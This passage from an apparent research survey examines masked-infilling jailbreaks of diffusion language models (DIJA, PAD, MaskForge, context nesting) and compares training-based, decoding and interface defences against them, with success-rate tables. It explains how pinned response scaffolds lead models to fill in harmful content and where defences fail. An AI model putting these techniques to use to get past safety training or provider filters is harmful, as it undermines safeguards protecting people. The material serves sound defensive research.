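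| Finished response | Keyword judge | Judge of the whole response | What the model revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The murderer is the [culprit]. | Success | Failure | Nothing |
| The doctor killed the colonel [in the end]. | Success | Success | Nothing |
| The murderer is the [gardener]. | Success | Success, unless the judge knows the ending | Nothing true |
| The murderer is the [doctor]. | Success | Success | The murderer |

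In an "empty jailbreak", the model appears to comply but provides nothing useful. Harmfulness scores help identify these cases. In Ma and colleagues' tests on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, PAIR succeeded on 67.0% of JailbreakBench requests, but its average harmfulness score was only 1.31 on a scale of 1 to 5, so at most 31% of the responses can have scored 2 or higher. If both figures describe the same responses, more than half of the apparent successes scored 1.

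DIJA's successes on the same model were more substantial, with a success rate of 70.0% and an average score of 4.48. MaskForge scored 4.87. The two measures disagreed in the opposite direction for PAD, which succeeded on only 8% of JailbreakBench requests to LLaDA2.0-mini but had an average score of 3.20. This suggests that many responses partly complied with the request without meeting the stricter test for success.

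Judges also assign harmfulness scores to the whole response, so these scores do not solve the problem in the second row of the table. This matters in a test by Gan and colleagues, who masked part of each of a set of existing harmful answers and had LLaDA-8B-Instruct fill in the missing text. The attack succeeded 97.75% of the time with 30% of the answer masked, 96.5% with 70% masked and 85.5% with 90% masked. At 30%, a judge might have counted many of the responses as harmful from the visible text alone. The 90% result is better evidence that the model supplied harmful content.

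Ma and colleagues found the opposite trend. Average success on JailbreakBench rose from 62.0% when the model filled a tenth of the scaffold to 78.8% when it filled nine-tenths. A likely reason is that Gan and colleagues' visible text came from a harmful answer, so showing more of it raises the score. MaskForge is meant to leave the harmful content for the model to write, so pinning more of the scaffold leaves less room for the content the judge checks for.

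A fairer measure would subtract what the attacker supplied:

$$\Delta = H(q, x_P, x_M) - H(q, x_P)$$

Here $H$ is a judge's harmfulness rating, $q$ is the request, $x_P$ is the pinned text and $x_M$ is the model's text. The second term is the rating of the scaffold with its slots blank. In "The doctor killed the colonel [in the end]", the model supplies only the bracketed words, so the two ratings are the same and the model's contribution is zero. The judge would also need a reliable answer to check against, or it would give the model credit for a wrong answer, such as naming the gardener as the killer.

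By this measure, the attacks with neutral pinned text are the most convincing. DIJA with fixed ordering words succeeded on 54.8% of HarmBench requests, and the ordering words alone would be rated near the minimum for harmfulness, so almost all the harmful content came from the model. The same is true of PAD. A test that masks only one sentence of a harmful answer can show that a model fails to refuse, but its success rate is weak evidence of how much the attacker gained.

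To measure what an attacker gains from the jailbreak, researchers would need to give the same scaffold to a freely available model without refusal training and compare the answers. If that model fills the slots equally well, the attacker gained nothing by jailbreaking the protected model, even though its safety training failed.

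## Training models to refuse inside a partly written response

Ordinary refusal data doesn't include harmful requests paired with answers that have begun to comply but still have gaps. Several groups have tried to train models on such examples. The most thorough attempt is A2D ("any-order, any-step defense") by Jeung and colleagues. In their own tests, it cut DIJA's success rate from over 80% to almost zero. In another group's retrained version, DIJA still worked about a quarter of the time, and a newer attack remained nearly as effective as it was without the defense.

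### How A2D works

A2D fine-tunes a model whose original training is already complete. It uses two kinds of data: harmful requests with answers that comply, and safe answers to both harmless and harmful requests. Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a request and its answer.
2. Sample a masking rate between almost 0 and 1, and mask each token of the answer with that probability.
3. If the answer is safe, set the original tokens as the targets, as usual. If it is harmful, set the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks where a response stops, as the target at every masked position.
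4. Score the denoiser's predictions at the masked positions and adjust the network.

The loss keeps its usual form, and only the targets $z^i$ are new:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in S} -\log p_\theta(z^i \mid q, \tilde{y})\right], \qquad z^i = \begin{cases} \text{end} & \text{if } y \text{ is harmful} \\ y^i & \text{if } y \text{ is safe} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the request, $y$ the answer, $\tilde{y}$ its masked copy, $S$ the set of masked positions and $t$ the masking rate.

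Suppose the developer of the model that protects a novel's ending uses this method. The harmful answer is "The murderer is the doctor". In the table, *end* stands for the end-of-sequence token.

| Request | Answer as the denoiser sees it | Targets in ordinary training | Targets in A2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The murderer's name | The murderer is the □ | doctor | *end* |
| The murderer's name | □ murderer □ the □ | The, is, doctor | *end*, *end*, *end* |
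| The murderer's name | □ □ □ □ □ | The, murderer, is, the, doctor | *end* five times |
| The murderer's name | I □ reveal the □ | can't, ending | can't, ending |
| The novel's setting | The novel is set in □ | Devon | Devon |

Even harmless words such as "is" get the end token as their target when they belong to a harmful answer. The developer therefore only has to mark which answers are harmful, not which words make them harmful.

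The first two rows cover the case missing from refusal training. They also avoid the problem that a refusal seldom fits into text that has begun to comply. The end token takes up one position and doesn't have to fit the grammar, so it works even in a one-word slot. Given the scaffold "The murderer is the □. The motive was □, and the weapon was the □", a model trained this way puts end tokens in all three slots, so the attacker gets back only the pinned words they supplied.

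A2D also answers the conditioning argument, which is that even a perfectly trained model might comply because refusals almost never contain the pinned text. In A2D's training data, text from a compliant answer to a harmful request is always paired with an end token.

Jeung and colleagues describe the trained model as containing an implicit classifier. If $h(c)$ is the probability that a context $c$ is harmful, and $g(w \mid c)$ is the probability the model would otherwise give to a word $w$, then roughly

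$$p(\text{end} \mid c) \approx h(c), \qquad p(w \mid c) \approx \big(1 - h(c)\big)\, g(w \mid c)$$

If the model would otherwise give "doctor" a probability of 0.95, an $h(c)$ of 0.98 lowers it to 0.019. If the request and scaffold look innocent and $h(c)$ is only 0.05, the probability stays at about 0.90. On this reading, A2D protects a model only when it can recognize harm in the visible text, to the extent that it does, so attacks that hide their purpose should succeed more often than attacks that state it.

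The choice of token affects capability more than safety. When Jeung and colleagues replaced the end token with "the", "claim" or a symbol the model had never seen, DIJA still succeeded at most 3.1% of the time. But scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.2 with the end token to between 55.3 and 60.5. They argue that models already produce long runs of end tokens as padding, so learning to produce more of them has little effect on anything else.

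The training used only 3,021 examples from BeaverTails, 1,733 of them harmful, and went through them ten times. None of the harmful answers came from DIJA, so any resistance to DIJA has to carry over from training on ordinary harmful text.

### Results against attacks

Jeung and colleagues tested A2D on 160 HarmBench requests. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, before and after A2D. PAIR and ReNeLLM change only the user's message, while prefilling and DIJA write into the response.

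| Model | Blank start | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Prefilling | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 14.6 → 2.1 | 77.5 → 12.3 | 56.5 → 16.7 | 69.6 → 1.9 | 82.9 → 1.3 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 12.7 → 5.0 | 70.6 → 11.3 | 58.3 → 22.1 | 67.7 → 3.8 | 82.7 → 3.5 |
| Dream-v0-Instruct-7B | 0.2 → 0.0 | 11.0 → 3.8 | 41.5 → 9.4 | 64.0 → 0.0 | 84.4 → 0.0 |

The 1.3% on LLaDA is two requests out of 160. Given the number of requests, the 0.0% on Dream is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. On three other collections of requests, DIJA succeeded at most 1.3% of the time against any of the three models. Changing the decoding order made little difference, and DIJA's success rate never exceeded 3.8% across five orders.

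ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside another task, remained the most effective attack. The classifier reading predicts this, because a disguised request is harder for the model to recognize. A2D also had only a small advantage over preference training here. On LLaDA, ReNeLLM succeeded 16.7% of the time after A2D and 19.2% after preference training, whereas DIJA succeeded 1.3% and 45.0% of the time.

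Jeung and colleagues built a harder test, called the fill-in-the-sentence test (FITS). They took harmful answers, masked one sentence in each and had the model restore it. The compliant text on both sides of the gap makes the model more likely to fill it in. A2D brought the attack's success rate close to zero on all three models and to exactly zero on Dream, where every other training method they tried left it above 60%.

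The drop must come from what the model wrote in the gap, because every version of the model received the same pinned text.

A2D depends on a single token, which an attacker could target. Jeung and colleagues added instructions to ReNeLLM that discouraged the model from ending its response. The attack's success rate fell from 17.5% to about 13% on LLaDA and from 9.4% to below 4% on Dream, perhaps because the extra instructions made the requests look more suspicious. These tests changed only the user's message and did not cover attackers who control the decoding loop.

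Jeung and colleagues also applied the method to two autoregressive models, training them to output the end token immediately after a harmful opening. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 47.5% to zero on Qwen-2.5-7B and from 46.3% to zero on Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate of PAIR barely changed on Qwen, from 11.9% to 11.3%. As with the diffusion models, the training helped most when the harmful text was already in the response.

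FITS and the altered ReNeLLM requests were new tests, but the other attacks predate A2D. None of the attacks that insert text into the response adapted that text to the defended model.

### The cost to ordinary use

A model that ends every response immediately would pass every test above, so a defence of this kind also has to leave normal answers alone. On standard benchmarks, A2D mostly did. These are average scores before and after:

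| Model | General | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 66.6 → 66.2 | 41.4 → 40.6 | 32.6 → 35.0 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 66.4 → 66.9 | 46.9 → 44.8 | 32.0 → 35.6 |
| Dream-v0-Instruct-7B | 63.0 → 62.2 | 57.2 → 55.9 | 57.4 → 57.4 |

A2D's largest loss was 2.1 points, in mathematics on LLaDA-1.5. Refusal training on the same source of data was a weaker defence and lowered mathematics scores by more, between 4.4 and 10.3 points.

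The evidence on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is less clear. XSTest is a set of requests that sound dangerous but aren't, much like asking how many murders the average crime story contains. Models trained with A2D refused none of the XSTest requests, while models given refusal training or preference training refused some.

Jeung and colleagues then took the 70 longest requests of a similar kind from another collection, OR-Bench. The table shows the percentage that each model answered:

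| Further training | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-v0-Instruct-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 45.7 | 14.3 |
| A2D | 47.1 | 54.3 | 12.9 |
| Preference | 44.3 | 20.0 | 12.9 |
| Refusal | 25.7 | 28.6 | 4.3 |

Among the models with further training, A2D had the highest compliance on LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 and tied with preference training on Dream. Jeung and colleagues describe its compliance as the highest across models, but it answered six fewer requests than the original model on LLaDA and one fewer on Dream. On LLaDA-1.5 it answered six more. With 70 requests, none of these differences is firm evidence of harm or benefit. Compliance on Dream was low mostly because the original model already refused about six in seven of these requests.

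Both tests use only requests without pinned text, so they don't show whether a model with A2D will still fill gaps in a harmless document that discusses a crime, such as a half-finished review of a murder mystery. If the model refused by mistake, it would put an end token in the middle of a paragraph, which would be a conspicuous failure.

A2D also lets a developer stop generation early, because the end token's probability rises when the model detects harm. Jeung and colleagues checked this probability at the leftmost masked position in the first decoding step and halted if it exceeded a threshold. They used the leftmost position because end tokens also follow a short, harmless reply such as "okay", and a check on later positions would mistake that reply for a refusal.

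On LLaDA-1.5, a threshold of 0.9 made refusals of 520 AdvBench requests six times faster and wrongly stopped 1.6% of XSTest requests. A threshold of 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times faster but wrongly stopped somewhat more requests. The speedup applies only to requests the model refuses, so a service that receives few harmful requests would benefit little.

The signal is also available later in decoding. If the response to a request for a plot summary starts innocently but drifts towards "The murderer is the", the probability of the end token should jump. Jeung and colleagues show an example in which the model repeats a compliant opening and then produces only end tokens.

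### Three other training methods

The other methods differ from A2D mainly in what response text the model sees during training. The last column gives DIJA's success rate on JailbreakBench requests to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, before and after training. The MOSA figure comes from Yamabe and Sakuma, and the others come from each method's own developers.

| Method | Response text visible in training | What the model learns to write | DIJA, % |
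|---|---|---|---|
| A2D | A random part of a harmful answer | An end token in every gap | 87.5 → 1.3 |
| Refusal-aware denoising alignment | A DIJA scaffold | A stock refusal | 81.0 → 25.0 |
| Recovery alignment | Scattered tokens of a harmful answer | Any response that a reward model rates highly | 92.0 → 35.7 |
| MOSA | None | A refusal within tokens 20 to 60 | 92.0 → 86.7 |

The studies used different judges and DIJA scaffolds, so small gaps in the last column are not meaningful. But the final rates differ widely despite similar starting rates. The method whose training includes no compliant text did by far the worst.

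Wen and colleagues, who developed DIJA, also proposed **refusal-aware denoising alignment**. They turned about 10,000 harmful requests into DIJA scaffolds, paired each with a standard refusal and trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct to produce it. On HarmBench, the attack's success rate fell from 55.5% to 32.5%. The training data came from the same procedure as the attack, so this result is weaker than it looks. A2D, which uses no DIJA scaffolds in training, did far better.

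The placement of the refusal may be part of the reason. In one passage, Wen and colleagues describe putting the refusal where the harmful text would have gone. In another, they append it to the scaffold and mask only the refusal. Under the second arrangement, the model would learn to add "I can't help with that" after the scaffold but would get no practice at leaving the slots empty. The JailbreakBench results provide weak evidence of this. After training, the keyword judge counted 19% of responses as successes and the judge model counted 25%, so at least six responses in 100 contained a phrase from the keyword list but were still rated harmful by the judge model. The evidence is weak because the list includes words that can appear in a harmful answer.

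The training also reduced capability more than A2D's did. Scores fell on five of seven benchmarks, with the largest drop on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 32.4 to 27.5. Wen and colleagues call the work preliminary and note that they did not mix in general data to preserve other skills.

**Recovery alignment** is Yamabe and Sakuma's response to the priming vulnerability they had found. It uses reinforcement learning. At each training step, they take a harmful answer, keep a few randomly chosen tokens, mask the rest and let the model finish the response. A separate reward model scores the result for safety and usefulness, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely:

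$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(q, r_T)\big], \qquad r_k \sim m_k(\cdot \mid r), \quad r_T \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, r_k)$$

Here $r$ is the harmful answer, $m_k$ is the masking rule that leaves as many tokens visible as there would be after $k$ decoding steps, $r_T$ is the finished response, and $R$ is the reward. The value of $k$ rises steadily during training, so the model trains first on responses with little harmful text and then on harder ones with more.

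In the novel, the visible tokens might be "colonel" and "syringe". The model could earn a high reward by writing "I won't say who killed the colonel or who held the syringe", because two words leave enough room to build a refusal around them. With 30 words in fixed places, there may be no sensible refusal that fits.

The training worked less well when more text was already in place. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, inserting about four tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 44.0% of the time before training and 1.3% after. With about 32 tokens, the rate fell only from 96.7% to 50.7%. PAD, which inserts a few short words with long gaps between them, dropped from 67.3% to 1.0%. DIJA, which inserts more text with shorter gaps, still succeeded 35.7% of the time after training. A2D avoids this difficulty because its refusal doesn't have to make sense.

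Yamabe and Sakuma also ran the best available test of whether refusal training fails because it doesn't cover partly written harmful responses. They repeated the procedure with the same data, reward model and algorithm, but always started from a fully masked response. DIJA then succeeded 82.3% of the time, compared with 35.7% after recovery alignment, and PAD succeeded 40.7% of the time. Since the two procedures differed only in whether harmful tokens were visible at the start, the gap between DIJA's two success rates is the effect of training on partly written responses. Results on LLaDA-1.5 were nearly the same. On MMaDA, which complied with most plain harmful requests even before this training, DIJA still succeeded 70.0% of the time after recovery alignment.

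LLaDA-8B-Instruct's average score on 11 capability benchmarks barely changed, from 52.2 to 52.6, but its score on the HumanEval programming test fell from 22.0 to 17.1 and its TruthfulQA score rose from 47.6 to 53.4. Setting $k$ too high made training unstable, and the model learned to earn rewards by producing meaningless text. The ReNeLLM attack still succeeded 72.3% of the time.

**MOSA**, from Xie and colleagues, works on the middle of the response. Its reward compares a safe phrase $s^+$ with a harmful one $s^-$, each at whichever position $j$ between tokens 20 and 60 suits it best:

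$$R = \max_{j} \log p_\theta(s^+ \text{ at } j) \;-\; \max_{j} \log p_\theta(s^- \text{ at } j)$$

A further penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Every safe phrase ends with an end-of-sequence token. Even if an attacker gets the model to begin with "The murderer is", the response should reach a refusal within a few dozen words and stop. Training took about 12 minutes on two graphics processors.

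Xie and colleagues designed MOSA for an attacker who can send any number of messages but cannot write into the response. A scaffold's pinned tokens may occupy the positions where the refusal should go, which would explain why MOSA did so little against DIJA in Yamabe and Sakuma's tests. It did more against PAD, whose success rate fell from 67.3% to 32.3%, probably because PAD leaves most of the middle of the response free. MOSA reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack within its intended scope, from 44.3% to 27.3%.

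### An outside test of A2D

Ma and colleagues wanted to know whether MaskForge, their adaptive infilling attack, could get past existing defences. They trained their own version of A2D and tested it on JailbreakBench. For Dream, they report these success rates:

| Attack | No defence | Retrained A2D |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | 66% | 30% |
| DIJA | 79% | 26% |
| MaskForge | 94% | 85% |

Jeung and colleagues had reported 0.0% for DIJA on the same model and benchmark. The retest therefore raises the separate questions of why DIJA still worked and why MaskForge worked so much better.

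The most likely answer to the first question is that Ma and colleagues' copy of A2D gave the model less exposure to the behavior A2D is meant to teach. They used one pass over the data and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the original used ten passes and a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. They also repeated the safe examples five times for each pass over the harmful ones. With the original data, that ratio would cut the harmful share of training from 57% to 21%. Their masking rates ran from 0.1 to 0.9, so the model also had less practice on nearly complete answers.

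The copy's score on GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems, also fell from 66% to 16%, and its score on the MBPP programming test fell from 54% to 12%. Light training alone can't explain these drops. Ma and colleagues write that they set up the training to preserve such abilities. In the original study, Dream with A2D scored 81.8% on GSM8K and 57.5% on MBPP.

In the retest, Ma and colleagues also trained a version of Dream with nearly the same settings, but with worded refusals as targets instead of end tokens. Its GSM8K score fell to 22% and its HumanEval score from 64% to 13%. This version was not trained on A2D's targets but lost about as much capability as the A2D copy, so the fault probably lies in the training procedure they shared. Because the copy was so badly damaged, its 26% is poor evidence about the A2D that Jeung and colleagues built. The retest does show that the method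 is easy to get wrong, and a developer who follows the published idea with different settings may end up with neither the safety nor the capability.

The copy is a less likely answer to the second question, because all three attacks faced the same weights. That model stopped roughly two-thirds of the DIJA attacks that used to work, but only about a tenth of the MaskForge ones. Ma and colleagues argue that MaskForge exploits structural tendencies that lie deeper than the surface refusals these defences change. The classifier reading of A2D suggests a more specific explanation, that MaskForge may give the model less to recognize. DIJA states the harmful request openly, while MaskForge rewrites both the request and the scaffold and leaves the harmful details out of its pinned text. ReNeLLM, which also disguises requests, was the attack that the original A2D handled worst.

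Part of the gap may come from the number of attempts. MaskForge had five tries at each request in this comparison, while PAD and DIJA normally make one. If DIJA had a 26% chance of success on each of five independent tries, at least one would succeed $1 - 0.74^5$, or about 78%, of the time. This estimate is generous to DIJA, because a request that fails once is more likely than average to fail again. Still, MaskForge's 85% over five tries and DIJA's 26% on one try could reflect attacks of fairly similar strength.

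The retest therefore weakens any claim that A2D stops infilling attacks in general, but it doesn't overturn the original DIJA results. A2D's near-zero rates are for prefilling, DIJA and FITS, none of which adapts its pinned text to the defended model's responses. How a properly trained A2D would do against MaskForge is unknown. To find out, researchers would need to run MaskForge against the models Jeung and colleagues trained, give DIJA the same number of attempts, and check that the defended models can still do arithmetic.

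## Limiting who can fix response text, and changing how it is decoded

A provider can block masked-infilling jailbreaks by not letting users write any part of the response. This works however the model was trained, but only on computers the provider controls. Defences that change the prompt or the decoder have the same limit, because anyone who runs the model themselves can leave them out.

### Who can pin response text

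DIJA needs write access to the response before decoding begins, but not the model's weights, gradients or raw scores. He and colleagues class DIJA and PAD as white-box attacks, the usual term for attacks that use a model's internals. Li and colleagues call DIJA "partial white-box" because the attacker controls only the starting tokens. The second label is more accurate, and the difference matters in practice because a hosted service could grant this access through an editing feature while keeping the weights and everything else secret.

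Anyone who runs an open-weight model can fix text in its response. Wen and colleagues point out that common software for running open models passes tokens straight to the network, with no serving layer to remove masks. The same applies to later open-weight releases, including DiffusionGemma.

| Access | What the user can write | Possible attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The message, any part of the response, the decoder itself | All |
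| Hosted, with infilling in the response | The message and text around the gaps | DIJA, PAD, prefilling, prompt-only attacks |
| Hosted, accepting a response opening | The message and the first words of the response | Prefilling, prompt-only attacks |
| Hosted, messages only | The message | Prompt-only attacks, including forms typed into the message |

### What hosted services accept

Autoregressive services show how much depends on the interface. Wen and colleagues note that OpenAI's did not let users write the assistant's side of the conversation, while Anthropic's explicitly supported it. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, sent seven commercial models, most of them from late 2025, the 520 AdvBench requests with and without a compliant opening. These are the attack success rates in percent:

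| Model and interface | Plain request | With an opening |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, fill-in-the-middle | 40.6 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 1.7 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.5 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.8 | 83.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The two DeepSeek rows are the most relevant to infilling. Without any attack, switching from the chat interface to fill-in-the-middle raised compliance from 1.7% to 40.6%, probably because a fill-in-the-middle request looks like a document to complete and lacks the usual markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Li, Zhen and colleagues argue that safety training depends heavily on those markers.

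Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the openings but complied with only about 18 of the 520 requests, so letting users write response text makes an attack possible but doesn't guarantee that it works. The GPT results are harder to interpret because, if OpenAI's interface didn't let users write response text, the opening probably reached the model as an earlier message instead of the start of its answer.

Diffusion services are newer, and less is known about them. Wen and colleagues report that closed models such as Inception's Mercury and Seed Diffusion did not accept raw masks from the public. They wrote this before Mercury 3 came out and did not test DIJA on either model. They also predict that providers will eventually offer some form of infilling, because it is one of the main advantages of diffusion models.

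Structured output can also let users fix response text, even if they can't submit raw masks. Inception advertises output that follows a schema, and a service can enforce a schema in at least two ways. It can write the field names into the response as pinned tokens and let the model fill in the values, which creates a scaffold partly in the user's words. Or it can let the model write everything and reject tokens that would break the format. Either method is compatible with the advertised guarantee, so the guarantee does not show whether a Mercury user can pin text. It is similarly unclear whether a fill-in-the-middle feature places the user's text in the response or keeps it in the message as material to edit.

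### The Gemini Diffusion result

He and colleagues reported the first jailbreak of Gemini Diffusion in 2026. The model had no public API, so they entered ten JailbreakBench requests by hand. Five produced unsafe output. They call the evidence preliminary. With ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

The attack, context nesting, puts the request inside a structured document in the user's message and asks the model to complete the document. In the novel example, the message might contain an unfinished catalogue record with an empty field for the murderer. The response still starts fully masked, so the attacker doesn't fix any of its text.

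On open models, where He and colleagues could test more requests, typed forms often worked as well as pinned ones. Context nesting succeeded on 86% of JailbreakBench requests to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, against 81% for DIJA. Most of this success seems to come from the surrounding document. ReNeLLM succeeded 63% of the time on the same model, but its rewording step without the nesting succeeded only 9% of the time. Typed forms were much less effective on Dream, where context nesting succeeded 33% of the time and DIJA 90%.

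The Gemini result therefore shows that preventing users from fixing response text does not make a diffusion model safe. It does not show how Gemini Diffusion would respond to a scaffold, because nobody outside Google could give it one in this test. It also does not point to a weakness specific to diffusion, since ReNeLLM's nesting technique was designed for autoregressive models. Success rates for DIJA and PAD come from open models, and applying them to a closed system assumes both that its interface lets users fix response text and that its safety training is no better than LLaDA's or Dream's.

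### What a provider can restrict

**Removing mask tokens from user input** is the simplest measure. It stops users from inserting gaps for the denoiser to fill, and it doesn't affect ordinary chat. People with legitimate edits then need another way to mark gaps, such as a separate field in the interface, and the provider has to decide what that field accepts. Users can still type underscores as blanks, but the denoiser receives these as ordinary text.

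**Reserving the response for the model** blocks prefilling, DIJA and PAD completely, but it also takes the most away from legitimate users. A librarian can no longer fix the field names of a catalogue record, and a programmer can no longer fix the surrounding lines of a function. As a compromise, a provider could try writing the fixed text itself from an approved list of words. This probably wouldn't stop PAD, because the words it fixes are neutral and would pass almost any review.

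**Limiting the number of masked slots** is the only restriction that Wen and colleagues tested. Allowing only one slot cut DIJA's success rate on HarmBench requests to LLaDA-8B-Instruct from 55.5% to 31.5%, still well above the 17.7% for plain requests. With two slots, the rate was 48.5%, so the limit has to be strict. A one-slot limit still lets an editor replace a paragraph, but a form with six fields would take six requests. An attacker could also fill a scaffold one slot at a time unless the service links the requests.

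**Checking where committed tokens came from** means recording whether the user or the model wrote each one. The denoiser's input doesn't include this record, so a separate program would have to act on it. For example, the service could first run the request with a blank response, and fill the user's scaffold only if the model did not refuse. A direct request for the murderer's name would be stopped, but the librarian's request for a catalogue record would pass, even with a "murderer" field in the form. This check should catch DIJA more often than MaskForge, which disguises the request. It would also add an extra generation before every infilling job, including those from honest users.

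**Screening the filled text** works regardless of how the attacker obtained it, including by context nesting. The filter must read the pinned and generated words together, because "doctor" alone gives no sign of harm. But it may then flag text because of what the user wrote rather than what the model added. A novelist who wants one adjective replaced in a murder scene could trigger it, although comparing the text before and after filling would reduce such errors. Screening also delays the output, which matters for a product sold on speed. Grok 4.1 Fast had a separate safety mechanism that returned errors for some requests, and the attack success rate stayed at 7.3%. A fair test of a filter needs a separate judge, because if the filter is also the judge, the measured success rate is zero by definition.

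None of the five measures works once the weights are public, because users can then run the model without the provider's filters, limits or records. Only behaviour trained into the weights remains. A2D has the advantage of being trained in this way, although a determined user could remove its effect by fine-tuning.

### Safety prompts and perplexity filters

The remaining defences change what goes into the model or how it decodes. They suit hosted services that offer infilling and so must let users fix parts of the response. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) tests several of them alongside its own method, providing a second set of results for DiffuGuard, the defence by Li and colleagues.

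The table shows attack success rates in percent. Li and colleagues used AdvBench requests for these attacks, while Yusuf and colleagues used WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. The two studies also used different judges, so the rates are comparable only within each study.

| Study | Defence | LLaDA, DIJA | LLaDA, PAD | Dream, DIJA | Dream, PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | None | 98.7 | 93.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
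| | Safety reminder | 97.5 | 30.6 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| | Perplexity filter | 90.2 | 86.0 | 91.9 | 94.0 |
| | DiffuGuard | 51.9 | 59.6 | 6.9 | 31.2 |
| | DiffuGuard and reminder | 39.0 | 24.4 | 14.3 | 37.3 |
| Yusuf and colleagues | None | 59.5 | 45.6 | 61.7 | 15.4 |
| | Safety reminder | 60.8 | 15.6 | 60.3 | 8.8 |
| | Perplexity filter | 12.2 | 41.3 | 13.2 | 15.4 |
| | DiffuGuard | 51.7 | 46.4 | 6.4 | 17.4 |
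| | Safety-Aware Denoiser | 57.4 | 29.6 | 54.8 | 14.8 |
| | Safety-Aware Denoiser and DiffuGuard | 50.9 | 30.2 | 3.1 | 15.0 |

A safety reminder is a short instruction to respond responsibly, placed around the user's request. An optimized safety prompt is a string of text that an algorithm selects to make refusals more likely. Wen and colleagues found that neither weakened DIJA much. They reused an optimized prompt from earlier work on autoregressive models, so one optimized for a diffusion model might work better.

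Both later studies confirm that reminders do almost nothing against DIJA. On LLaDA, however, a reminder cut PAD's success rate by about two-thirds in each study, probably because PAD's longer gaps leave the model room to act on the reminder.

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable. Wen and colleagues declined to test one, arguing that a row of masks makes every input to a diffusion model look improbable, including harmless ones. In the two later studies, filtering reduced DIJA's success rate on LLaDA by 8.5 and 47.3 percentage points. Differences in the threshold or in which text was scored could explain the gap. The larger reduction is of little use to a provider unless the filter is also tested on harmless forms, which have the same mixture of words and masks.

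### DiffuGuard

DiffuGuard makes two changes to decoding. The first adds randomness to the choice of which predictions to commit, most strongly in the early steps, so that a confident compliant word does not always win. The second, audit and repair, looks for signs that a scaffold has pulled the model away from its normal reaction to the request. It compares the network's average internal state for the request alone, $h_{\text{request}}$, with its state for the full input, $h_{\text{full}}$:

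$$\text{SD} = 1 - \frac{h_{\text{request}} \cdot h_{\text{full}}}{\|h_{\text{request}}\| \, \|h_{\text{full}}\|}$$

If this safety divergence exceeds a threshold, the decoder masks part of the first block again, bans the removed tokens from returning to the same positions, and refills those positions.

Nearly all of DiffuGuard's protection against infilling comes from the repair. On LLaDA, DIJA succeeded 51.9% of the time with both parts of the defense, 51.9% without the added randomness, and 98.1% without the repair. In Li and colleagues' main result, average success across six kinds of attack fell from 47.9% to 14.7%, but that defense also included a safety reminder. With DiffuGuard alone, average success fell to 27.8%.

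The repair can lower the attack success rate without causing more refusals. In the worked example from the novel, the denoiser gave "doctor" a probability of 0.95 and "gardener" 0.05. If the repair removes "doctor" and bans it, "gardener" is the only suspect left. The response still appears to comply but names the wrong person. The attack has then failed, but an honest user whose document triggered the repair by mistake would also get a wrong answer, stated confidently.

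The audit also depends on identifying which part of the input is the request. This is easy with DIJA, which puts the full request first. If the request is itself disguised, the model may react little to it from the start, leaving the comparison without a useful baseline. That could explain why, in the study by Yusuf and colleagues, which used disguised requests, DiffuGuard reduced DIJA's success on LLaDA by only 7.8 points and did not reduce PAD's at all. It does not explain why DiffuGuard's result against DIJA on Dream was nearly the same in both studies, at 6.9% in one and 6.4% in the other.

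Li and colleagues found no significant harm to ordinary answers or to harmless requests. A harder test for a service that sells infilling would use harmless scaffolds, because any scaffold changes the model's internal state to some extent.

### Refusal-aware early commitment

Wang and colleagues based refusal-aware early commitment (RAEC) on their finding that refusal words often appear during decoding and then fade. RAEC checks the opening positions during the early steps. If refusal words keep enough probability at a position for three steps in a row, and clearly outweigh words of agreement, the decoder immediately commits the most likely refusal word.

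On HarmBench requests, RAEC reduced DIJA's success rate from 40.5% to 34.0% on LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% on Dream. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by less than 0.3 points on either model. On StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, DIJA succeeded less than 9% of the time even without RAEC, so there was little room for improvement.

RAEC's benefit on LLaDA does not seem specific to infilling, since the success rate fell by 5.5 points for plain HarmBench requests and 6.5 points for DIJA. The test may also have favoured RAEC, which checks for refusals at the start of the response, where many of these scaffolds apparently left space.

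### The Safety-Aware Denoiser

The Safety-Aware Denoiser keeps a collection of harmful texts and steers away from them. In the early steps, it compares the partly written response with each text and lowers the probability of words that the closest matches have at the same positions. If $p(w)$ is the denoiser's probability for a word and $p_{\text{unsafe}}(w)$ is its weighted frequency in the collection at that position, the new probability is

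$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \propto p(w)\left(\frac{p(w)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(w)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is larger when the response resembles the collection more closely.

It cut PAD's success rate on LLaDA from 45.6% to 29.6%, but DIJA's only from 59.5% to 57.4%. These figures use the best setting Yusuf and colleagues found for each combination, so a provider that had to choose one setting in advance might see smaller reductions.

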